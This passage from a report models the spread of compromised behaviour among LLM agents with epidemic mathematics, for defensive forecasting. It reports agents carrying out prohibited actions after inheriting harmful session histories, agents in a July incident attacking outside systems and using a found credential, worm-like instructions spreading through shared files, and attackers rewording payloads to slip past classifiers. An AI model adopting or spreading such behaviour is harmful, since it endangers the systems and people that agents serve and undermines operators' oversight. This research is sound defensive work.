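Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session can become susceptible again. The main difference from the earlier models is that a susceptible session can become infected without any exposure, which the researchers call accidental mutation. If this happens with probability p at each decision, and the agents make M independent decisions, the probability of at least one spontaneous start is

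1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of starting unsafe behaviour, the chance of at least one start in a million independent decisions is 63%. The researchers note that decisions are not independent, because a shared prompt or model version can make many sessions go wrong together.

Spontaneous starts change what the epidemic threshold means. This is easiest to see in the SIS model, with an extra rate ε at which susceptible sessions go wrong by themselves:

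di/dt = (ε + β i)(1 − i) − γ i

Suppose an infected session recovers after an hour on average (γ = 1), and one susceptible session in a thousand goes wrong by itself each hour (ε = 0.001). Setting di/dt to zero gives the share infected in the long run:

| R0 = β/γ | Infected, without spontaneous starts | Infected, with spontaneous starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.9% |
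| 1.0 | 0% | 3.1% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |

If infections can start spontaneously, the infection never disappears for good, and R0 determines how far each start spreads. When R0 is below 1 and few sessions are infected, each start leads to an average of 1/(1 − R0) infections, including the first, or ten for an R0 of 0.9. Operators who bring R0 below 1 will still have incidents, though most will stay small. If they reduce only the rate of spontaneous starts, large outbreaks will happen less often but will still be as large.

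The infected share alone is also not enough to tell whether the behaviour is spreading. If R0 were 0.9 and one session in a thousand went wrong by itself each hour, about 1% of sessions would be infected. The share would be almost the same if nothing spread and one session in a hundred went wrong by itself each hour. Restricting communication would help greatly in the first case but not at all in the second.

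### Two model families

Agents built on different language models may differ in how readily they adopt unsafe behaviour and how often they pass it on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* accounts for these differences with a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology. Each entry is the average number of sessions in one model family that an infected session from the same or another family infects before it recovers. It equals cq/γ, where c is the contact rate, q the adoption probability and γ the recovery rate for that pair of families.

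Take two hypothetical families, A and B:

| | Infected by one A session | Infected by one B session |
|---|---|---|
| A sessions | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B sessions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An outbreak confined to A sessions or to B sessions would die out, because each A session infects only 0.5 other A sessions on average and each B session only 0.3 other B sessions. An outbreak that spreads between the two groups can grow, because each A session also infects 0.4 B sessions and each B session infects 1.2 A sessions. If 200 A sessions and 100 B sessions are infected, the next generation contains 200 × 0.5 + 100 × 1.2 = 220 A sessions and 200 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.3 = 110 B sessions, an increase of 10% in each group.

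This growth factor of 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it serves as R0 for the whole population. The eigenvalues x of this matrix solve

x² − 0.8x − 0.33 = 0

which gives 1.1 and −0.3. The outbreak grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation once the two families have settled into a ratio of two to one. Before that it can look harmless. A single infected A session infects only 0.9 others on average, so the first generation seems to be below the threshold.

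A developer who tested each family separately would therefore conclude that neither could sustain an outbreak. The matrix also shows where a defence would work. Halving the number of B sessions that each A session infects, from 0.4 to 0.2, lowers the largest eigenvalue to 0.9. Halving the number of A sessions that each B session infects, from 1.2 to 0.6, has the same effect.

In the July incident, two models shared a board, and at least one GPT-5.6 agent used a credential it found there. No one has estimated the four numbers for those models.

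### Continuing another agent's work

The Tencent researchers tested one part of their model, the chance that an agent adopts unsafe behaviour after exposure. They wrote 20 scenarios about everyday work such as issuing refunds, releasing software and handling patient data. Each scenario offered one prohibited action and one safe way to finish the job. The researchers ran every scenario once under each of three conditions:

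- In the normal condition, the agent received a legitimate task.
- In the direct condition, the agent received a request to do something harmful.
- In the inherited condition, the agent received the history of a session that had already begun to carry out the same harmful request, with the prohibited action pending, and the message "Continue".

A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals produced these histories in advance. A protected log recorded whether the tested agent then carried out the prohibited action itself.

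| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The direct request serves as a control, showing how much of the rise from 0–5% to 40–95% occurs without an inherited history. Averaged over the four models, the harm rate was about 1% on normal tasks, 40% after a direct request and 69% after an inherited history. A direct request alone therefore accounted for more than half of the increase.

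The remaining effect is clearest for DeepSeek. The history turned nine scenarios from safe to harmful and none the other way. Qwen obeyed nearly every direct request, and the history turned two scenarios harmful and one safe, so the test provides almost no evidence about the history's influence on Qwen. With 20 runs per condition, each scenario accounts for five percentage points. Two other models that received the pending action as plain text showed the same pattern.

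The adoption probability also depended on how much of the history the agent received. The researchers gave two of the models histories cut off at about a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs in which the cut came at a complete action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 shortened runs, but it didn't complete the safe alternative either, timing out in 22 and leaving the other 38 unresolved. Counting all harmless runs as resistance or recovery would therefore make agents look safer than they are.

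In the inherited condition, the harmful request appeared in the agent's own history as though its user had made it. A stranger's post on a message board has less authority, so these rates may be too high for an incident like the one in July. They may instead be too low where hundreds of other agents seem to approve of the plan. The researchers acknowledge that messages between real agents may differ in authority, format and content.

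### What the experiment leaves open

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* states that the experiment does not measure how often agents go wrong by themselves. Even if a model caused no harm in 20 normal tasks, its true rate of harm could be as high as 13.9%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A rate of one in a million would matter in a large deployment, but a test of 20 tasks would almost certainly miss it.

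The researchers also did not measure onward transmission. An agent that carries out a prohibited action may not pass anything on to other agents, and AgentWorm's trials showed that an agent can pass content on without acting on it. GLM-5.3's rate of 55% therefore cannot be used as the probability of infection in a threshold calculation.

They also did not observe a cascade, since each test covered only one handoff. In another check, they showed that information could pass between two supposedly separate test environments in the default setup of a public evaluation tool. But they gave the receiving environment the address it needed, and no language model took part. They did not test whether agents would find such a channel by themselves and use it to spread unsafe plans, though the July agents had found one in OpenAI's software store.

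### Records that would separate contagion from common cause

Comparing agents that read a message with agents that did not can make the message appear to cause attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents have impossible tasks, and half of those 200 will attack an outside system whatever they read. If all 200 search for shortcuts and find the board, while the other 800 never look and never attack, then 50% of the readers attack and none of the non-readers do, even though the messages had no effect.

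Random assignment would solve this problem. A developer could randomly split agents with the same model, tasks and reasoning budgets into two groups in a contained environment, and let only one group read other agents' messages. The isolated group would show how often the behaviour starts without those messages. If 10% of the isolated agents and 60% of the connected ones attacked, about a sixth of the attacks in the connected group would probably have happened anyway. Repeating the experiment with a different prompt or model version would show how much each affects the behaviour.

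After an incident, investigators need a record of everything each session read, when it read it, and what it then did and passed on. The record must include sessions that read the same content and behaved safely, because investigators can't estimate the adoption probability without them. It must also include each session's model version, prompt, task, budget and starting time. If the tasks caused the behaviour, sessions should go wrong after a similar amount of work, regardless of when they read the board. If messages caused it, sessions should go wrong soon after reading them, however long they had been running.

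METR had much of this information for the agents on the board, far more than anyone had for Code Red or Mirai. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They had to reconstruct the time of each action. In tests on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but errors could reach several hours where a transcript contained few clues.

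Such detailed records can show both copying and separate invention in the same population. On 9 July an agent created a folder on the board for messages from other agents and called it a mailbox. Nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created one and called it an inbox. Other inboxes followed. One agent examined an existing inbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and created its own with the same kind of name. A count of folders would show only that the practice grew. The agent's reasoning is evidence of copying, and so is the shared name, because an agent that invented the idea separately could easily have chosen another word.

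However, an agent's own account is not always reliable. The agent that founded the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had apparently inspired them. Investigators can avoid relying on such accounts by planting harmless, unique markers in some messages and checking where they reappear. A marker that reappears in another session proves that information travelled there, but investigators still need to compare that session with unexposed ones to show that the information changed what the agent did.

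## What a model of spreading agent compromise needs

The SIS model gives every agent the same number of contacts c, adoption probability q and recovery rate γ, so it would use little of the detail in records like METR's. Researchers can replace these assumptions one at a time, but each replacement requires more data.

### Who reads whom

The SIS model reduces an agent's contacts to an average number, but how those contacts are arranged also matters. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives an R0 for unsupported claims of 0.86 among agents connected in a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network. R0 was therefore below the epidemic threshold of 1 in the ring and above it in the scale-free network, though the scale-free network may also have had more links.

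To include the arrangement, let A_ij be 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 otherwise. Let p_i be the probability that agent i is infected. While infections are rare,

p_i(t + 1) ≈ (1 − γ) p_i(t) + q Σ_j A_ij p_j(t)

The first term is the chance that agent i was already infected and nobody has cleaned it. The sum adds the chance of catching the infection from each agent it reads. Repeating this step makes the infection grow by a factor that settles at 1 − γ + qΛ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A. The infection therefore grows only if

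q/γ > 1/Λ

Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this threshold for any network with two-way links. If every agent has c contacts, Λ equals c and the threshold is the same as Kephart and White's. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends Chakrabarti and colleagues' result to many other compartmental models, including some with temporary immunity, and finds that the network affects the threshold only through Λ.

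Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 100 agents that never contact one another. The average agent has about two contacts, so the homogeneous model gives a threshold of 1/2. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula, ⟨d⟩/⟨d²⟩, gives a threshold near 1/50 because it assumes that links connect agents at random. The largest eigenvalue of this network's adjacency matrix, Λ, is √100, or 10, so the threshold 1/Λ is 1/10.

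The eigenvalue is a better guide to when an infection will die out than to when it will spread. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved that below the threshold, the expected duration of an SIS outbreak grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. They also found that the duration can grow this slowly above the threshold. In a very large star-shaped network, like the coordinator's, even an infection at ten times the threshold dies out quickly.

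Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, give a similar counterexample for the SIR model. They arrange the hosts in a ring, and each infected host has one chance to infect each of its two neighbours, with probability q, before it recovers for good. Λ is 2, so the formula puts the threshold at q = 0.5. But at q = 0.8, an outbreak from one host reaches only nine hosts on average, however large the ring is, because it can spread only at its two ends and each end stops at the first failed infection.

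The starting point matters as well. In the same SIR model, on a star with 10,000 outer hosts and q = 0.005 (half the threshold), an outbreak that starts at the centre infects 51 hosts on average, while one that starts at an outer host infects about 1.3. R0 is a single number for the whole population, so it cannot reflect this difference.

Agents' links are also often one-way. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) maps the replies among 5,981 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Only about 20% of the links ran in both directions. The average agent had replied to 11.7 others, but at least half had replied to no more than one. An agent that replies to another has probably read something the other wrote, but agents also read posts without replying, so the network of possible infections is probably denser than the network of replies.

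The direction of links changes the effect of hubs. Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks*, studied large random networks in which the number of others a node can infect is unrelated to the number that can infect it. In these networks, the epidemic threshold depends on the average number of contacts, not on how unequally they are distributed.

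Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents have 4 readers each and the other ten have 400 each, for an average of about 8. If the ten popular agents read about as many others as everyone else does, the threshold is 1/8. If each also reads 400 others, it is about 1/200, as in the earlier example of 1,000 PCs. A widely read agent lowers the threshold only if it is also unusually exposed. In the extreme case of a one-way chain of agents, Λ is zero, so no infection can persist, but one that starts at the top can still pass through every agent on its way down.

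Müller and Metz add that the threshold is highly sensitive to differences in infection rate between links. Near the threshold, the infection may be confined to a small fraction of nodes, so a random sample of agents could easily miss it.

### When the contacts happen

A map of contacts leaves out their order, which determined who was exposed in the shared-file simulation. Valdano, Ferreri and colleagues (2014), in *Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks*, include the order by dividing the record into snapshots. Each snapshot t has its own contact matrix A(t), and they multiply the matrices

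(1 − γ) + q A(t)

in chronological order. The infection grows if the largest eigenvalue of the product exceeds 1. Changing the order of the snapshots can change the product, so two records with identical totals can have different thresholds.

The calculation agreed well with simulated outbreaks on six networks, including recorded contacts at a conference and a high school. It assumes that the recorded period repeats, so its accuracy depends on the length of the record. In the school, the estimated threshold varied with the pupils' daily routine until the record was long enough. In an artificial network with irregular bursts of contact, a record shorter than an average infection distorted the estimate. A log of one afternoon's messages would therefore be a poor basis for modelling agents that stay infected for weeks.

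Valdano and colleagues show that if infection and recovery are both much slower than changes in the network, the order of contacts no longer matters, and it is enough to count how often each pair met.

*The spreading of computer viruses on time-varying networks* (2019) finds that both the timing of contacts and differences in users' susceptibility matter for viruses that rely on tricking people. Some suitable data on agents already exist. *MoltGraph* (2026) follows 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days, and the top 1% accounted for 29% of all engagement. But a record of one public site leaves out private messages and shared files.

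### Contact networks can be redesigned

Malware may also start spreading over a different network from the one that was measured. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) compared four networks that malware could use: internet addresses, shared administrator accounts, e-mail address books and e-mail traffic. To stop an epidemic by protecting the best-connected users, defenders would have to cover about 10% of users in the address-book network but 87% in the e-mail traffic network. A virus writer could switch from one to the other by changing where the virus looks for addresses.

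Agent malware has the same flexibility. Zhang and colleagues used web pages, skills and direct messages, and each route connects a different set of agents. Software settings also add or remove links. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, the Tencent researchers examined 14 deployments of agent evaluation software. One tool's default setup let information pass between test environments, while another tool gave each project its own network and blocked the connection the researchers tried. They distinguish such potential links from actual contacts, which occur only when one session takes in what another has produced. A model built on potential links would overestimate the spread, but one built only on past contacts would miss routes that agents have not yet used.

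Balthrop and colleagues recommend a defence that works on any network: limiting how many new connections a machine can make in a given time. The Nimda worm tried to connect to about 400 new web servers a second, while normal use involved one or fewer. A limit of one per second would have slowed the worm by a factor of 400 with little effect on ordinary traffic. Such a limit would also slow an agent that suddenly messages hundreds of strangers, but it would do much less against infections in shared files, which spread at the pace of ordinary work.

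### Adoption that depends on other agents

In SIS, every exposure has the same chance q of causing infection, so m exposures infect an agent with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. If q is 0.1, one exposure infects 10% of agents and two infect 19%. This is called simple contagion. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) describes complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several others have endorsed it.

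Simple and complex contagion can respond to the same network in opposite ways. Suppose agents form a circle and each communicates with the two nearest agents on either side. If adoption requires two endorsements, two adjacent adopters can convert the next agent on each side, and the behaviour travels around the circle. A single link to the far side doesn't spread the behaviour, because the agent there hears from only one adopter. Under simple contagion, where one contact is enough, that link could start a second outbreak. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* concludes that complex contagions depend mainly on how many links connect two parts of a network, and that long-distance links can slow them down.

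That conclusion depends on people rarely adopting after a single endorsement. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that if people sometimes adopt with fewer endorsements than usual, long links speed up the spread after all. A model of agent compromise therefore needs measurements of how agents respond to one exposure as well as to many.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this for political posts. They told an agent based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, and asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Neither the number nor the fraction of sharers was enough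 to predict the response.

A post's content mattered most when few other accounts had shared it. When one of three accounts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, but at most 23% of the time if it was any of the three other posts. On a sparse network, only the gun-rights post could spread from a small share of the population to most of it.

Baumann and Starnini then used the measured responses to predict the outcome in networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions were accurate when they included the number of accounts each agent followed. Predictions from a single curve based only on the fraction of sharers were wrong, especially on networks with hubs. This was a favourable test because the agents had no memory and saw the same prompt in the measurements and the simulations.

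Many of these outbreaks also needed a critical mass. On the network with hubs, between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population. An R0 calculated for a single infected agent does not measure this threshold.

The source of a claim also affects adoption. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents whether they believed a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. A plausible forecast needed three endorsements from expert peers to reach a 50% chance of adoption, or about nine from unreliable peers. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted a forecast after one endorsement, while highly sceptical agents never accepted it. In networks of 30 agents, forecasts near the tipping point reached 67% of agents when contacts were clustered and 43% when they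 were random.

In the shared-file simulation, most assistants adopted the malicious goal after reading a single infected file. This is close to simple contagion, so a model of it doesn't need this refinement. Complex contagion seems more relevant to the July incident, where an agent could see that many others had already joined the attack.

In the equations, q becomes a function of the content, its source, and how many of an agent's contacts have already adopted the content. Researchers should also treat repeated messages from one agent separately from messages sent by several agents, because the two may have different effects.

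### Copies of one model

SIS also treats each agent's decision as independent, but thousands of agents may run the same language model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt could affect all of them at once.

Suppose each infected agent meets two others, and malicious payloads succeed in 40% of meetings on average. If the outcome of each meeting is independent, R is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and every outbreak dies out. Now suppose 40% of payloads work on every agent and the rest work on none. The average success rate is still 40%, but the payloads that work have an R of 2.

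The difference grows with every generation. With independent decisions, one infected agent leads to an average of 0.8^10, or about 0.1, new infections in the tenth generation. With shared decisions, the average is 0.4 × 2^10, or about 410, as long as enough agents are left to infect. An attacker can also try several payloads and keep the one that works.

Testing ten payloads on ten agents each would show whether the agents' decisions are independent or shared. If they are independent, most payloads will infect a few of the ten agents, but if they are shared, each payload will infect all ten or none. Testing 100 different payloads once each would not reveal the difference, because about 40 would succeed in either case. A model can represent shared decisions by drawing a separate value of q for each payload and keeping it fixed throughout the outbreak.

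Real agents probably fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares agents' errors on 50 forecasting questions. The errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models. For a group of n forecasters with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

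n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. These figures concern forecasting errors, and nobody has shown that the correlations are the same for malicious instructions.

Using several models should still help. If a payload works on only one model and half the agents run it, each infected agent in the example meets one vulnerable agent instead of two, and R falls from 2 to 1. But the number of brands is a poor measure of this protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that models with shared components are more likely to produce correlated outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. The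 entries of a next-generation matrix should therefore come from testing the same payload on each model.

### Files as a second population

A model of assistants that share files needs to count infected files as well as infected agents. Let I be the number of infected agents out of N, and F the number of infected files out of M in circulation. Each agent reads c files per step and adopts malicious content from an infected one with probability q. An infected agent writes w infected files per step, people clean infected agents at a rate γ, and files go out of use at a rate δ. Then

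dI/dt = c q (N − I) F/M − γ I

dF/dt = w I − δ F

In a hypothetical system of 100 agents, each agent reads two files and writes one per step. Infected agents taint half the files they write, so w is 0.5. The other parameters are q = 0.7 and γ = 0.1. Each step, the agents write 100 files and 5% of the files in circulation go out of use (δ = 0.05), so the number in circulation settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000.

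An infected agent lasts ten steps on average and taints five files in that time. Each file stays in use for 20 steps. The 100 agents read 200 of the 2,000 files per step, so each file has 0.1 readers per step, or two over those 20 steps. Each tainted file therefore causes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 infections, and R0 is 5 × 1.4 = 7.

Suppose operators clean every agent but leave 400 files tainted. One file in five is then tainted, so each agent faces an average of 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28 infections in the next step. If reads happen at random times, e^(−0.28), or 76%, of the agents will escape infection, and about 24 agents will be reinfected. Plain SIS predicts no new infections, because no infected agents are left.

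The two models can nevertheless look the same early in an outbreak. With these values, infections in the reservoir model initially grow by a rate of 0.114 per step, doubling about every six steps. An SIS model with the same γ can match that growth exactly, but it gives very different answers to other questions:

| | Model with files | SIS fitted to the same growth |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per step | 0.114 | 0.114 |
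| R0 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Agents infected in the long run | 86% | 53% |
| Cleaning rate needed to end the outbreak | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Reinfections in the step after cleaning all agents, with 400 tainted files | 24 | 0 |

The SIS model underestimates R0 because in it an infected agent infects others only until someone cleans it. In the model with files, many of the infections an agent causes come much later, so the same growth requires a higher R0.

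Retiring all files sooner would not lower R0 if agents kept reading and writing at the same rate. If each file lasted half as long, for example, half as many would circulate, so each would have twice as many readers per step. Operators would have to target the tainted files. If they find and remove these at an additional rate s, R0 becomes 7δ/(δ + s), which falls below 1 only when s exceeds 0.3 per step. Combining file removal with agent cleaning is less demanding. With a cleaning rate of 0.3 for agents and a removal rate of 0.1 for tainted files, R0 is about 0.8.

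These equations still assume that every file is equally likely to be read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that a few widely read files and assistants caused most of the spread, so it suggests screening the most widely shared files first. A more detailed model would give each file its own readers and dates.

### Recovery, updates and adaptation

Cleaning an agent gives it no lasting immunity, as SIS assumes, but the recovery rate is probably not constant. Banerjee and Moghaddas also measured how readily agents gave up a belief they already held. They gradually increased the share of simulated agents that would never abandon the belief, until the whole population had adopted it. When they then reduced that share to zero, the population kept the belief. An agent's chance of correcting itself may therefore depend on how many of its contacts are still infected, and cleaning agents one at a time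 could be less effective than cleaning a whole group at once.

When recovery depends on people, the model also needs a limit on how many agents they can clean per step. Suppose each infected agent causes 0.2 new infections per step in a large population, and a response team can clean ten agents per step. If 40 agents are infected, they cause eight new infections per step and the outbreak shrinks, but if 60 are infected, they cause 12 and it grows. The same team can therefore succeed or fail depending on when it starts. With a constant γ, the team's capacity would instead grow with the outbreak.

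A software update can change the adoption probability, q, of every copy of an AI model at once. In the example with files, an update that reduced q from 0.7 to 0.07 would lower R0 from 7 to 0.7. But infected memories and files would remain, and agents whose operators had not installed the update would still be vulnerable. An epidemic model should record each agent's software version and let q change on the date of the update. A new version could also raise q, so developers would need to repeat the tests.

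Attackers also respond to such changes. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers stopped searching for effective instructions against xAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the infection was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna had been similarly resistant at a comparable stage, but a much longer search eventually found instructions that spread. A low q measured against one payload may therefore reflect a short search.

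The same applies to detection. An off-the-shelf classifier flagged all the infected memories from the study's main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for wording it misses. Forecasts should therefore state which payload, software version and defences they assume, and modellers should re-estimate the parameters when any of these change.

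### Measuring and testing the model

Each addition creates new parameters, and a curve of infected agents cannot determine them all. The example with files shows that it may not even distinguish an R0 of 2 from one of 7. To estimate such a model, researchers would need:

- Transmission trees from logs of what each agent read, wrote and passed on, including exposures that did not lead to infection.
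- The number of vulnerable agents, taken from operators' records instead of the outbreak curve, with each agent's language model, software version and settings.
- The time of every contact, over a period longer than a typical infection and long enough to include daily and weekly cycles.
- Results for the same payload on several copies of each model, and with different sources and numbers of endorsements.
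- The dates on which people cleaned agents, removed files, installed updates or restricted communication.

Current fits often rest on little data. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a model of spreading errors to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement of contacts. The first observed round sets the model's starting point, so only four points on the average curve remain to compare with a model that has two fitted rates. A close match shows that the model can describe these short curves, but a reasonable model would be unlikely to fail this test.

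Estimates should come with ranges that account for dependence between events in the data. *Share-Borne AI Virus* calculated uncertainty by resampling whole workflows, because events within one workflow affect each other. For Luna, the chance that a chain continued at each hop was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Across that interval, the number of hops it takes to lose half the chains ranges from 1.5 to 2.7. Dependence also matters when comparing payloads. Because adoption is correlated, ten outbreaks of one payload provide little information about how the next payload will spread.

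The strongest test of a model is to forecast outbreaks that were not used to fit it, preferably with new payloads and new groups of agents. Modellers should fix the parameters and publish the forecast before they see the result. If they give 90% ranges, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. Modellers should score their forecasts of new infections as well as the running total.

A forecast also has to be more accurate than a simple alternative. Modellers could compare short-term forecasts with the assumption that infections will keep growing at their recent rate, and forecasts of final size with the average size of earlier outbreaks. Plain SIS is a useful baseline for testing the network, the files and the correlations, each of which should improve the forecast when added. If a component does not, the data give no reason to include it in forecasts.

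### The case for simple models

Detailed models require many measurements. Baumann and Starnini queried the language model 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number of sharers, with up to 155 contacts per agent. This took more than two million queries per post, and the results apply to one language model and one prompt. A security team in the first hours of an outbreak will have a few rough counts and no time for such measurements.

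SIS may be good enough, depending on the decision. In the example with files, it forecast early growth correctly although its R0 was far too low. A team could therefore use it to estimate how many agents will be infected in three steps, but not to decide whether to reset every agent. That decision requires at least a rough estimate of how many infected files are in circulation, so adding an equation for files would help far more than a detailed map of contacts.

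Simple formulas can also give a cleaning rate high enough to end an outbreak, without a map of the network. In a network with direct contacts only, Λ cannot exceed the largest number of agents that any one agent reads per step. If that number is five and the chance of adoption at any contact is at most 0.1, a cleaning rate above 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per step is enough, though the rate needed may be much lower. This estimate no longer holds if agents share files or if a payload has a higher adoption rate than any the team tested.

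When data are scarce, running a simple model with several plausible parameter values is more informative than fitting a detailed model and reporting a single curve. If the outbreak dies out under all of these values, the missing details may not matter. If the result changes with the adoption probability or the number of tainted files, the team knows what to measure next.
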